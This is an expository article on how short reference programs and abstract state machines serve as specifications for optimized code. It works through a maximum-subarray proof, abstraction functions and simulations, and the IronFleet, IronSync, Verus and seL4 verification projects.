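# Refinement layers and simple reference implementations as specifications for optimized code

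## What does it mean for a short program to specify a fast one?

Programmers speed up code by storing partial results for reuse, handling several items at once and laying out data to suit the processor's memory. After enough of these changes, the code may bear little resemblance to the task it carries out. A short program that does the same job without regard for speed is usually much easier to read. If someone proves that the fast code does only what the short program would do, readers can study the short program to learn what the fast code does. A short, simple and usually slow program used this way is called a *reference implementation*. It is one kind of *specification*, any precise statement of what a program may do that people can prove or test the program against. A specification can also be a formula, or an abstract machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them.

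Running both programs on the same inputs finds many mistakes but seldom covers every input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that checks a billion pairs a second would need about seven months, but for two 64-bit numbers it would need around 10^22 years. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to reason from the mechanism's internal structure. The modern form of such a demonstration is a machine-checked proof, an argument in a formal language whose every step a computer verifies.

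The method has a long history. Dijkstra's *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) proposed building programs to be correct from the start, rather than proving them correct afterwards. Niklaus Wirth's *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1971) taught this using the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. By his estimate, a plain search over board positions would take about 7 hours, and the program he reached through a series of small design steps would take 0.09 seconds. He advised programmers to delay decisions about how to represent data as long as possible. In *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972), Tony Hoare showed how to prove such a decision correct, and called the paper a "belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work. Ralph-Johan Back, from the late 1970s, and Carroll Morgan,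 in the 1980s, developed the refinement calculus, a set of rules for turning a specification into code in small steps that each preserve correctness. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport studied systems that may run forever and asked when a map from the states of the low-level description to those of the high-level one must exist.

### An example: the largest sum of a contiguous run

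Take a list of whole numbers and find the largest sum that any unbroken stretch of it, or run, adds up to. In the Python language, a program that tries every run looks like this:

```python
def slow(a):
    best = a[0]
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i, len(a)):
            best = max(best, sum(a[i:j+1]))
    return best
```

The two loops choose where a run starts and where it ends, and `a[i:j+1]` picks out the items in between. A list of a million items has about 500 billion runs, so nobody would use `slow` on one. The fast program passes over the list once. It keeps the best sum that ends at the current item, and the best sum so far:

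```python
def fast(a):
    ending = best = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        ending = max(ending + x, x)
        best = max(best, ending)
    return best
```

On the list 3, −4, 5, −1, 2 the slow program tries fifteen runs and finds that 5, −1, 2 gives the most, 6. The fast one goes through these values:

| Current item | `ending` | `best` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −4 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
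| −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |

Both return 6. To show that they agree on every list, a proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop begins and that each pass through the loop keeps true. Here the invariant has two halves. After the program has dealt with the first k items,

- `ending` is the largest sum of any run whose last item is item k;
- `best` is the largest sum of any run within the first k items.

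For k = 1 the only run is the first item, and both variables hold its value. Now suppose that the invariant holds after k items and the next item is x. A run that ends at x is either x alone or a run that ended at item k with x added. Adding x to all of those earlier sums preserves their order, so the best extended run has the sum `ending + x`. The best sum of a run ending at x is therefore the larger of `ending + x` and x, which is the new value of `ending`. Any run within the first k + 1 items either ends at x or lies within the first k, so the larger of the new `ending` and the old `best` is the correct new value of `best`. After the last item, `best` is the largest sum of any run in the list, which is also what `slow` returns. The two programs are therefore *equivalent*, which for deterministic programs that always return means that they give the same output on every input.

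The argument shows that each program computes the largest sum of any run, without pairing the steps of one with the steps of the other. Dijkstra wrote that comparing two programs directly is worthwhile only when their computations break up into actions that match one to one, and those of a double loop and a single pass do not. Somebody has to think of the invariant, which is usually the hard part.

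One step of the proof used the fact that adding the same number to two sums preserves their order. This is true of whole numbers and of Python's integers, but many languages store integers in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that grows too large wraps round to a negative value. With 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, the slow program returns 127 for the list 100, 28, −1 and the fast one returns 100. The correct answer is 128. The proof for the Python version therefore does not apply to the 8-bit version.

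The list −2, −1 shows a different problem. Both programs return −1, the largest sum of any nonempty run, but if the empty run counts, with its sum of 0, the answer should be 0. For a trader who may stay out of the market, 0 is right, while −1 is right for one who must pick at least one day. The first line of `slow`, `best = a[0]`, excludes the empty run. Its author made that choice without stating it and may not have noticed it. If the line were `best = 0`, a common way to start such a loop, `slow` would count the empty run, and a matching change to `fast` would make the new pair equivalent too. Two reference programs that differ by a few characters can therefore each have a sound proof of equivalence to a fast program, yet give different answers.

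### Refinement as inclusion of behaviours

Equivalence is too strict a requirement when a specification allows more than one result. Suppose the program must return the run itself instead of its sum. On 2, −2, 2, three runs reach the maximum of 2: the first item, the last item and the whole list. If the specification allows any of them, a fast program that always picks the first such run is correct, though it is not equivalent to the specification. It *refines* the specification, meaning that every behaviour of the program is one the specification allows.

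"Behaviour" here means what an outsider can observe. For a program that returns, that is the result for a given input. For a server that never stops, it is the whole sequence of visible states. Cock, Klein and Sewell, in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, state the definition in a compact form. A concrete system C refines an abstract one A if, for every starting state s and every sequence of input events e,

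outcomes(C, s, e) ⊆ outcomes(A, s, e).

Two systems are equivalent when this inclusion holds in both directions. If both are deterministic and always return, each set has exactly one member, so inclusion in one direction implies equality. For programs like `slow` and `fast`, proving refinement therefore proves equivalence.

Under this definition, a program that never produced any outcome would refine anything, because the empty set is a subset of every set. In *Data Refinement Refined*, He, Hoare and Sanders avoid this problem by considering only operations that have at least one outcome from every state. For systems that run indefinitely, proof writers usually separate *safety* (the system never does anything wrong) from *liveness* (it eventually does something useful), and either prove liveness on its own or leave it out.

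### Matching states and steps

A long-running system may have infinitely many behaviours, and these may be infinitely long, so a proof of refinement cannot go through them all. The proof becomes manageable if we view the system as a state machine, as Lampson (2023) recommends for reasoning about any computer system, and reason about one step at a time.

In the abstract, a queue is a sequence of items in which new ones join at the back and the oldest leaves from the front. A program might store it in an array of four slots, with one variable for the position of the front item and another for the number of items. Suppose the slots, numbered from 0, hold c, junk, a and b, the front is at slot 2 and the count is 3. Reading three slots from slot 2 and wrapping round at the end gives the queue a, b, c. This reading rule is an *abstraction function*, which maps each concrete state to the abstract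 state it represents. The value in slot 1 doesn't affect the result, so many concrete states represent the same queue.

Hoare's 1972 method requires every operation to preserve an invariant on the concrete data (the front position lies between 0 and 3, the count between 0 and 4) and to agree with its abstract counterpart. For example, to remove an item, the program moves the front to slot 3 and lowers the count to 2, and the abstraction function now gives b, c. Dropping the first item of the abstract queue a, b, c also gives b, c. Once every operation does both from every state that satisfies the invariant, code that uses the queue can treat it as a plain sequence.

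For state machines the proof has the same shape, and Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2015), in *IronFleet*, lay it out in three parts. The prover defines an abstraction function. She shows that it takes every initial state of the concrete machine to a legal initial state of the abstract one. Then she shows that whenever the concrete machine steps from one state to another, some legal sequence of abstract steps leads from the image of the old state to the image of the new one. That sequence can have any length:

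- One step is the usual case: the program removes an item, and the abstract queue loses its first element.
- Zero steps will do when nothing changes in the abstract. If the program copies its items into a larger array, one at a time, the abstraction function goes on reading the old array until the copy is complete, and the queue stays the same throughout.
- Several steps may be necessary when the program does more at once, for instance when it hands over three items in a single operation.

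By induction, every run of the concrete machine then corresponds to a run of the abstract one. A concrete step can match zero abstract steps only if the specification allows states to repeat, so Abadi and Lamport consider only specifications for which such repetition, which they call *stuttering*, makes no difference.

Refinement can hold even when no abstraction function exists. One of Abadi and Lamport's examples is a system that displays ten arbitrary values in turn. The specification chooses all ten before displaying the first, while the implementation chooses each value as it displays it. An observer cannot tell the two apart, but no function can compute, from the implementation's current state, values that it has yet to choose. Abadi and Lamport therefore add variables to the implementation for the proof, without changing its visible behavior. A history variable records the past, and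 a prophecy variable anticipates later choices. They prove that, under three conditions on the specifications, adding such variables always makes an abstraction function possible. Lamport and Merz (2020) acknowledge in *Prophecy Made Simple* that these prophecy variables are awkward, and offer an easier kind.

Another solution, from He and colleagues, is to replace the function with a relation, so that one concrete state may correspond to several abstract ones. Such a relation is a *simulation* if it links the initial states, every step preserves it, and linked final states look the same from outside. A *downwards* simulation works forwards in time. From linked states, every concrete step must have an abstract step that leads to linked states again. An *upwards* simulation works backwards. For linked states after a concrete step, it requires an abstract step that leads there from linked states.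 This kind is needed when the specification makes a choice before the implementation does. Either kind is enough to prove refinement, and He and colleagues show that every refinement can be proved using the two together.

### Chains of proofs and what they rest on

If the code refines a middle description and the middle description refines a top one, the code refines the top one, because a subset of a subset is a subset. The abstraction functions compose too, with the lower one applied first. A prover can therefore split the proof into stages that each handle one difficulty, such as the byte layout of messages or the logic of the algorithm. Readers of the top description can skip the middle ones. If both proofs go through, a mistake in the middle description cannot make the code violate the top one. Such a mistake usually makes one of the proofs fail.

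Reading the top layer alone is still not quite enough. Abadi and Lamport point out that if one description puts −3 in a register and another puts the bits 1111100 there, nobody can tell whether they agree without a rule for reading bits as numbers. That rule belongs to the *trusted base*, everything that people assume is correct without proof. IronFleet's trusted base includes its top-level specification, a short main loop, the compilers, the Windows operating system, the hardware and the tool that accepted the proof. Such tools have two main designs.

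In a *proof checker* such as Isabelle/HOL, which Cock and colleagues used, a small core program checks that each inference follows from the rules of logic. People and automatic search procedures supply the inferences. Only the core has to be trusted, because it rejects any invalid inference, including those caused by errors in the search procedures.

An *SMT solver* is an automatic tool that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit strings or arrays can be satisfied. In the largest-sum proof, let s be the sum of some run that ends at the previous item. The invariant gives s ≤ `ending`, and the proof needs s + x to be no larger than the new value of `ending`. A verifier gives the solver the opposite claim, that s ≤ `ending` and s + x > max(`ending` + x, x), and asks for integers that make it true. If the solver reports that there are none, the step holds for all integers, without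 anyone writing out the reasoning. People must then trust the solver's entire search code and the program that turned the proof step into a formula. Some solvers also record their reasoning for a small checker to verify, which again reduces the amount of code that must be trusted. When solvers fail, they mostly fail to prove correct code rather than accept incorrect code. Hawblitzel and colleagues note that their solver can fail on correct code because no procedure settles every formula that contains "for all" and "there exists", and the developer then has to add hints.

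The same tools can check a compiler or an optimizer. One way is to prove the compiler or optimizer correct for every program it might receive, but this is a large job, and later changes may invalidate part of the proof. *Translation validation* instead checks each output against its input. If an optimizer replaces a 32-bit multiplication by 8 with a left shift of three bits, the validator uses a solver to look for a 32-bit number on which the two results differ. If none exists, the replacement is safe for all 4.3 billion inputs, however the optimizer arrived at it. The trusted base therefore includes the validator but not the optimizer. If the solver runs out of time, the validator has to reject a replacement that may have been correct, and the compiler keeps the slower code.

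## How does a one-page state machine specify a distributed system?

A distributed system is a set of computers that cooperate by sending messages over a network, which may lose, delay or duplicate them. Its programmers have to consider every possible order of the machines' steps and messages. Its users usually want something they could describe without mentioning machines, such as a table of keys and values. In IronFleet, a method that Hawblitzel and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, the users' description is the top layer, and a proof shows that the code on all the machines together refines it. They used the method to build a replicated service, IronRSL, and a key-value store, IronKV, and they explain it with a toy lock service.

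### The lock service

A single lock passes between computers, or *hosts*. The abstract state is a list, the history, in which entry n is the host that held the lock in period n, called *epoch* n. Written in Python rather than in IronFleet's own language, the specification is:

```python
def spec_init(h):
    return len(h) == 1 and h[0] in HOSTS

def spec_next(old, new):
    return any(new == old + [x] for x in HOSTS)

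def spec_relation(sent, h):
    return all(p.epoch < len(h) and p.src == h[p.epoch]
               for p in sent if p.kind == "lock")
```

`spec_init` describes the legal starting states, and `spec_next` describes the legal steps, each of which adds one host to the end of the list. `spec_relation` connects the list to the real system. When a host receives the lock, it announces this in a lock message, and the relation requires every lock message for epoch n to come from the host at entry n. Each epoch has only one entry, so two hosts can never announce the lock for the same epoch. The relation covers only the messages that hosts send, so programmers can store whatever they like in memory. A system in which the lock never moves also satisfies all three functions.

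The layer below describes the hosts. Each one records whether it holds the lock and the number of an epoch, which starts at 0, and one host begins with the lock. A host can take two kinds of step:

- *Grant*: a host that holds the lock gives it up and sends another host a transfer message with the next epoch number.
- *Accept*: a host without the lock receives a transfer message, takes the lock, adopts the message's epoch and sends a lock message for it.

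Informally, these hosts should obey the specification because either one host holds the lock or one message in flight carries it. That invariant is too weak to prove by induction, since the network may deliver an old message again. Suppose A grants the lock to B for epoch 1, B grants it to C for epoch 2, and a late copy of A's message then reaches B. B does not hold the lock, so it accepts, and now both B and C hold it. If B then grants it to D for epoch 2, D announces an epoch that C has already announced, and no history can match both announcements. The simplified rules that Hawblitzel and colleagues print for illustration allow this. Requiring the message's epoch to be higher than the host's own in Accept prevents it.

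MIT's *6.5840 2026 Lecture 15* (2026), the notes for a class on IronFleet, sketches an invariant that does support induction. Call a transfer message stale if the epoch of the host it is addressed to has already reached the message's epoch. With the epoch numbers filled in, one of these is always true:

- One host holds the lock, no host has a higher epoch, and every transfer message is stale.
- No host holds the lock, and exactly one transfer message is not stale. Its epoch is one above the highest epoch of any host.

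The system starts in the first situation. A grant moves it to the second, and accepting the one fresh message moves it back. No node can accept a stale message.

The abstraction function now has to build a history from the hosts and messages. Entry 0 can be the host that began with the lock, and entry n the host that sent the lock message for epoch n. This works because IronFleet's model of the network keeps a record, used only in the proof, of every message ever sent. A grant then matches zero steps of the specification, and an accept matches one.

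### Three layers and two theorems

IronKV and IronRSL have the same three layers as the lock service:

| Layer | State | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A single abstract object, such as a list or table | The object changes |
| Protocol | All the hosts, with unbounded integers and sequences, and the set of messages sent | One host reads messages, updates its state and sends messages, all at once |
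| Implementation | Arrays, 64-bit integers and packets of bytes | One host runs its main loop once |

All three are written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier sends proof obligations to an SMT solver. Using one language for everything rules out a mismatch between the protocol proved correct and the one the code follows.

The proof that the protocol refines the specification concerns the whole system and needs invariants like the one for the lock. Its abstraction function is `PRef`. The proof that the implementation refines the protocol starts with a single host. A function `HRef` maps the host's arrays and 64-bit integers to their mathematical counterparts, and the person writing the proof shows that each pass through the host's code matches exactly one step of the protocol's host, without having to consider other machines. She then defines a function `IRef` for the whole implementation,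 covering all the hosts and the network. The difficult part is the network, where she has to show that the receiving host reconstructs the same data structure that the sending host turned into bytes.

Applying `IRef` and then `PRef` maps an implementation state to a specification state, and a final theorem shows that the two states always satisfy the relation between them.

This division lets programmers speed up the code without redoing the proof of the protocol. In IronRSL, for example, a leader has to know whether any of the votes it has collected mention a certain position in the log. The protocol defines the answer as a search through all the votes. The code also stores an upper bound on the positions mentioned, and skips the search when the position is above that bound. The programmer must prove that the bound is always valid, but that proof involves only one host. Hawblitzel and colleagues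 also found it easier to write each program twice. They first proved a slow version with immutable data correct, then replaced its data structures with mutable ones and proved only that the new version behaved the same way.

### Why overlapping steps can count as single ones

In the protocol layer, a host receives, computes and sends in one indivisible step. In a real run, other hosts act while it does these things. IronFleet handles this difference with *reduction*, which reorders a real run into one whose steps do not overlap, without changing what any host observes.

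Suppose host A receives a packet, host B receives a packet, A sends one, and then B sends one. A's packet cannot depend on what B just received, so A's send can be moved before B's receipt. In the reordered run, A's whole step comes before B's whole step, and every host still receives the same packets in the same order. A proof that covers the reordered run therefore covers the real one.

The reordering fails if a host may send and then receive within one step. Host A could send host B a question and receive the answer in the same step. B's operations must come after A's send and before A's receipt, so no reordering puts A's two operations side by side. IronFleet therefore requires each host to finish receiving before it sends anything in a step. A host can also learn something from the clock about the order of events elsewhere, so it may read the clock at most once per step, after its receives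 and before its sends. The same restriction applies to waiting for a packet, and to checking for one and finding none.

Dafny checks that the code follows these rules. For IronRSL the lemma takes two lines, and the verifier works through the ten possible actions by itself. For the 2015 system, however, Hawblitzel and colleagues argued only informally, on paper, that a program following the rules can always be reordered in this way. They later proved this in Dafny too.

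### A sharded store that looks like a hash table

IronKV stores values under keys and spreads the keys over several hosts, so that an administrator can move busy keys to machines of their own. Its state machine, again in Python, is an ordinary hash table:

```python
def kv_init(t):
    return t == {}

def kv_set(old, new, key, value):
    rest = {k: v for k, v in old.items() if k != key}
    return new == (rest if value is None else {**rest, key: value})

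def kv_get(old, new, key, value):
    return new == old and value == old.get(key)

def kv_next(old, new):
    return any(kv_set(old, new, k, v) or kv_get(old, new, k, v)
               for k in KEYS for v in VALUES)
```

`KEYS` and `VALUES` stand for all possible keys and values. `None` means no value, so setting a key to `None` deletes it. The functions contain no hosts, packets, moving keys or clients, and on their own would allow any entry to change at any moment. As in the lock service, a relation has to connect the abstract state with the messages, and a reader needs both the functions and the relation.

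In the protocol layer, each host has a table for its own keys and a map from every possible key to the host responsible for it. At first one host is responsible for everything. To move a range of keys, the host that has them sends the pairs to their new owner and updates its map. As with the lock, the main invariant is that each key belongs to exactly one host or one packet in flight. The abstract table can therefore combine the pairs on the hosts with those in the packets, and moving keys doesn't change it.

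A lost packet would break this, because its keys would vanish from the abstract table without a delete operation. A protocol that allows such losses cannot be proved to refine the specification, so Hawblitzel and colleagues added a component that numbers packets, waits for acknowledgements and resends whatever has not arrived.

The map from every key to a host is infinite, so no program can store it as it stands. The implementation keeps a short sorted list of key ranges. Suppose that A is responsible for keys below 1000, B for keys from 1000 to 1999, and A again for the rest. If the list stores where each range begins, it is

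(0, A), (1000, B), (2000, A).

To find the host for key 1500, the program takes the last entry that begins at or below 1500, which gives B. If keys 1200 to 1299 now move to C, the list must become

(0, A), (1000, B), (1200, C), (1300, B), (2000, A).

If a programmer forgot the entry for 1300, requests for 700 of B's keys would go to C, which has none of them. This mistake cannot occur in the protocol layer, where changing 100 entries of an infinite map leaves the others unchanged. In the implementation, the prover must show that the list agrees with the map on every key after each change, which it cannot do if an entry is missing.

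### Why linearizability specifies IronRSL

IronRSL runs the same deterministic program on several machines so the service survives if some fail. The machines must process requests in the same order, which they agree on using Paxos, a protocol that decides by majority vote. A new leader must hear from a majority before it proposes anything. Any two majorities have a machine in common, so the leader learns of any request that an earlier majority may have accepted for the same place in the order.

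The specification is *linearizability*, which leaves out all of this and requires only that the service produce the same outputs as one machine that handles requests one after another. Suppose a client sets a counter to 5 and receives confirmation, and another client then reads the counter from a replica that has fallen behind and gets 4. A single machine would never do this, so the specification forbids it. Linearizability suits a library because it applies to any deterministic program the library might run, and someone who wrote that program for a single machine can keep reasoning about it as if it still ran on one.

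Every replica executes each batch of requests, but in the refinement proof the single abstract machine must execute it only once. Hawblitzel and colleagues chose to advance the abstract machine when a majority has voted for the next batch, so the replicas' later executions correspond to no abstract steps.

### Proving that something eventually happens

A lock service that never moves the lock still refines its specification, so IronFleet also states liveness properties. For the lock, the property is that after any given moment, every host will hold the lock at some later time. A liveness proof must deal with infinite runs, whereas an invariant proof compares each state with the next.

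Hawblitzel and colleagues bring most of the work back to single steps by means of a chain of conditions, each of which eventually leads to the next. To show that condition C leads to condition D, they usually apply a rule of Lamport's called WF1, which has three premises:

- Once C is true, it stays true until D is.
- If the host performs a certain action while C is true, D is true afterwards.
- The host performs that action infinitely often.

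For the lock, C might be "A holds the lock" and D "a transfer message from A to B is in transit", with Grant as the action. The first two premises are about single steps. The third is awkward if the action is sometimes impossible, as Grant is for a host without the lock. IronFleet avoids this by using only actions that are always possible, such as "if you hold the lock, pass it to the next host, and otherwise do nothing". Each host then performs its actions in rotation, one per pass of its main loop, so a host with ten actions that runs the loop 1,000 times a second performs each action 100 times a second.

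The next step in the chain, from a message in transit to a message received, depends on the network. If the transfer message is lost and A does not resend it, nobody ever holds the lock again. Every liveness theorem therefore comes with assumptions. IronKV's theorem assumes that each host's main loop runs forever and that a message sent infinitely often eventually arrives. Under these assumptions, the resending component eventually delivers every packet given to it, but the theorem does not guarantee that clients get answers.

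For IronRSL, Hawblitzel and colleagues do prove such a guarantee: a client that keeps sending its request to all the replicas eventually gets a reply. No protocol for reaching agreement can achieve this under all conditions. The theorem assumes that there is a group of replicas, large enough to decide, for which the following is eventually true:

- Each replica runs its main loop at some minimum rate and never runs out of memory.
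- Messages within the group, and to and from the client, arrive within some maximum delay.
- No replica receives packets too fast to keep up.
- Every clock stays within some maximum error.
- No replica stops because a counter has reached its limit.

The program runs correctly without being given any of these bounds. The proof shows that the replicas work through their backlogs, that one of them becomes undisputed leader for long enough, and that this leader gets the request executed. The proof is 7,869 lines long, more than twice the 3,379 lines of the proof that IronRSL's protocol refines its specification.

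### Size, effort and speed

Hawblitzel and colleagues count their code in three categories. Summed by system, their figures are:

| Lines of code | IronRSL | IronKV | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 293 | 174 | 933 | 1,400 |
| Implementation | 2,941 | 1,340 | 833 | 5,114 |
| Proof | 19,985 | 9,754 | 9,514 | 39,253 |

The high-level state machines take up 85 of IronRSL's specification lines and 34 of IronKV's. The liveness specifications are longer, at 167 and 98 lines. Most of the lines the two specifications share describe the interface to the network and the operating system. A later section covers what else a reader of the short specification has to trust, and the bugs that other researchers found in IronFleet.

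The two systems have almost eight lines of proof for every line of implementation. Developing the method and building both systems took about 3.7 person-years. Checking all the proofs sequentially takes over six hours, but a developer who spreads the work over many cloud machines seldom waits more than eight minutes. Apart from unverified parts such as the client program, both systems worked on their first run.

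The verified systems were somewhat slower than unverified ones. Hawblitzel and colleagues ran IronRSL on three machines, replicating a counter. Its throughput peaked at 18,200 requests a second, within a factor of 2.4 of a Paxos implementation in Go. IronKV, tested with 1,000 stored keys and up to 256 client threads, peaked at 28,800 requests a second. The researchers call its performance "competitive" with that of Redis, a widely used key-value store, but give no ratio.

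They attribute part of the gap to verification. Mutable data structures are hard to verify, and every optimization needs a proof, so a team with limited time will make fewer of them. Another part comes from compiling Dafny to C#, which checks at run time for errors that the proof has already ruled out. The systems also lacked features that the baselines had, such as recovery from a crash that wipes memory but leaves the disk intact.

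### What later projects changed

An IronFleet host runs a single thread. Fast programs on one machine usually run many threads that share memory, and one thread can change data while another is using it. In *Sharding the State Machine*, Hance, Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to such programs with a framework called IronSync.

IronSync's simplest example is a bank with a lock for each account. A thread that transfers money locks two accounts and can't see the others, so a proof about that thread can't refer to the bank's whole state. IronSync gives each account an abstract record of its balance that exists only for the proof. The type system ensures that each record has one owner at a time. A thread that holds both locks owns both records, and can exchange them in one proof step for records with the new balances if the abstract rule for transfers allows it. Together, the records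 form a state machine for the whole bank, in which each transfer is a single step. A refinement proof can then proceed as in IronFleet.

Hance and colleagues verified two existing systems in this way, a library that copies a data structure to several processors' local memories and a cache for disk pages. The library's specification takes 104 lines and the cache's takes 185, though the cache also needs 586 lines for a model of the disk. The library posed a problem like Abadi and Lamport's display example, because when an operation takes effect can depend on later events. No abstraction function on single states would work, so they proved part of the refinement by reasoning about entire runs.

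IronSync needed about as much proof as IronFleet, 7.5 lines per line of code, but largely avoided its loss of speed. The verified library performed about as well as the original, and a database that used the verified cache stayed within 9% of its usual throughput. The work also uncovered three bugs in the originals, which their developers confirmed. However, IronSync does not prove liveness, or even that threads never block each other for ever.

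In *Igloo*, Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues (2020) object that IronFleet ties people to Dafny, whose solver handles only a limited logic. They instead write the abstract models in Isabelle/HOL and refine them until each component has its own description of the inputs and outputs it may exchange with its surroundings. Another verifier then checks ordinary code against that description. In their three case studies, which include a security protocol, the code is in Java and Python. Isabelle/HOL checks the theorem that joins the models to the code, but the theorem assumes that each code verifier is sound. The models can include an attacker who controls the network, whereas IronFleet assumes that nobody tampers with packets. Like IronSync, Igloo covers only safety.

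*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) describes a port of IronKV to Verus, a verifier for Rust-based programs. Rust's compiler already enforces ownership rules like those that IronSync relies on. On several systems, including IronKV, Verus checked code faster than Dafny or a variant of it and needed less proof per line of code. The paper reports an overall speed-up of 3 to 61 times. The port, in Verus' *verified-ironkv* repository, covers only the program that each host runs. The proof that the hosts together behave like a hash table remains in Dafny, so extending that guarantee to the new code would require showing that the Dafny and Verus descriptions of a host agree.

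## How does the method work for an operating-system kernel?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that provides only a few services. It runs programs, passes messages between them, manages memory and controls access, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

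### Four descriptions of one kernel

| Layer | What it contains | What links it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The effect of every request a program can make, in terms of sets, trees and functions | – |
| Executable specification | The algorithms and data structures, including pointers | A proof that people wrote and Isabelle/HOL checked |
| C code | The kernel that people use | A second proof of the same kind |
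| Binary | The processor's instructions | An automatic comparison, using the proof checker HOL4 and two SMT solvers |

The executable specification started as a prototype in Haskell, a language in which functions have no hidden side effects. The kernel's designers could run the prototype on a simulated processor and test real programs against it. A tool then translated it into Isabelle/HOL. An error in this translation cannot make the final theorem false, because the theorem relates the abstract specification to the C code and does not involve the Haskell program. Haskell programs need a support system that is much bigger than seL4 and pauses them to reclaim memory, so the team did not use the prototype as the kernel. They rewrote it in C by hand so that they could tune it for speed.

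### A tree that becomes a linked list

Programs in seL4 access objects, such as blocks of memory, through *capabilities*, each of which combines a reference to an object with a set of rights. A program with a capability to unused memory can create objects there, and the kernel records the capabilities to those objects as children of the original. If a capability to a block of memory has no children, no references to objects in that block remain, so the kernel can safely reuse it.

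In the abstract specification, this tree is a function from the location of each capability to the location of its parent. In Python, a dictionary can play the same role. If A has children B and C, and B has a child D, the dictionary is `{B: A, C: A, D: B}`. Moving a capability to an empty location only changes a name:

```python
def move_spec(parent, src, dest):
    def rename(x):
        return dest if x == src else x
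    return {rename(c): rename(p) for c, p in parent.items()}
```

In the executable specification, the capabilities form a doubly linked list, in which each entry points to the previous and next entries. Flags in the entries indicate their level in the tree. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each entry stored its depth. The tree above would be the list A, B, D, C with depths 0, 1, 2, 1, and an entry's parent would be the nearest earlier entry with a smaller depth. The relation between the two layers includes a similar rule.

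Moving an entry now means redirecting its neighbours' pointers. Winwood, Klein and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, print the C function, which in Python would be:

```python
def move(mem, src, dest, cap):
    node = mem[src].node
    mem[dest].cap = cap
    mem[src].cap = NO_CAP
    mem[dest].node = node
    mem[src].node = EMPTY_NODE
    if node.prev is not None:
        mem[node.prev].node.next = dest
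    if node.next is not None:
        mem[node.next].node.prev = dest
```

If a programmer forgot the last two lines, the entry after the moved one would still point back to `src`. The executable specification redirects that pointer, so the C code's final state would not match, and the proof linking these two layers would fail. If the executable specification contained the same mistake, the proof linking it to the abstract specification would fail instead, because that proof relies on the invariant that forward and backward pointers agree.

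The executable specification takes the same steps as the C function, but it also checks that `src` and `dest` are real locations before it updates their nodes. The C code skips these two checks to save time, so the prover has to show that they would always succeed. The C code also packs several fields into one machine word. The team wrote a small tool that generates the packing code and a proof that it is correct.

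The abstract specification also leaves more choices open than the executable specification. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread (a running program's stream of instructions) that is ready, or the idle thread, which does no work. In the executable specification, the scheduler searches a queue for each priority, from highest to lowest, and picks the first ready thread. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification, so someone who reads only that layer learns nothing about priorities.

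### How the correspondence statement reads

Klein and colleagues prove refinement by downwards simulation. Their model lets user programs change any memory they can access, in any way, between requests to the kernel, so the theorem also covers faulty and malicious programs. Daum, Billing and Klein later made the model more precise in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*, so that each program can reach only the memory that the kernel has mapped for it.

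One request can run through many functions, and the provers need a statement they can apply to a few lines at a time. Cock and colleagues say that a concrete fragment corresponds to an abstract one if the following holds for every pair of related starting states that meet the fragments' preconditions:

- For every outcome of the concrete fragment, the abstract fragment has an outcome with a related final state and a related return value.
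- If the concrete fragment can fail, for instance by violating an assertion, so can the abstract one.

Because of the condition on failure, proving that the abstract specification never fails also proves that the executable one never does. Two functions correspond if their first halves correspond, their second halves correspond, and the first halves leave the state as the second halves require.

For the C code, Winwood and colleagues use a similar statement, but it assumes that the executable specification does not fail, which the proof above has already established. For example, the specification of the move operation fails if there is no entry at `src`, so the C proof can assume that the entry exists. Reusing the earlier result let them largely avoid proving invariants about the C code. When they gave their tool the whole move function at once, it produced an 800-line formula to prove.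 When they worked through the function piece by piece, they needed 25 lines of proof.

### From C to the processor's instructions

The 2009 theorem covered the kernel only down to its C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how they removed that assumption. They first tried CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The compiled kernel crashed because the scripts that combined the compiled pieces relied on behavior specific to GCC, the usual compiler. That was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem covers only programs that obey the C standard, and kernel programmers deliberately break it in places, for example by treating an integer as a memory address.

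Translation validation checks GCC's output against the kernel's C code. A tool in HOL4 uses a detailed model of the ARM processor to turn each compiled function into a logical description. Other tools translate this description and the C function into a common form, and the solvers Z3 and Sonolar check that the compiled function refines the C one. If there are loops, the tool searches for points where the two versions can be matched and reasons by induction from one such point to the next. The solvers use facts about memory from the earlier proofs where the C standard gives no guarantee.

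At GCC's first optimization level, the tool succeeded on every function in the original proof except those that deal directly with the hardware, whose correctness the proof had assumed. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses, it succeeded on 214 of 266 functions. Most of the others contained hardware code that the model did not cover, and 13 were failures of the tool itself. The system calls that the team measured were 15% to 38% slower at the first level than at the second.

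### Ordinary kernel code as the specification for a faster version

Programs on a microkernel send each other messages constantly, so seL4 has an optional *fastpath*, 287 lines of hand-tuned C for the most common cases. Sending a message and waiting for the reply took 220 processor cycles on the fastpath and 1,522 on the ordinary path. The fastpath has no abstract specification of its own. Klein and colleagues wrote an executable specification for it, proved that the C code refines this specification, and then proved that the specification refines the ordinary path in the existing executable specification.

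The hard part was that the fastpath does things in a different order. One system call sends a reply and then waits for the next message. The ordinary path completes the reply before it looks up the capability for waiting, while the fastpath does all its checks first. To show that the order makes no difference, the team identified the part of the state that the lookup depends on and proved that replying never changes it. Verifying the whole fastpath took one experienced person about five months and 5,913 lines of proof.

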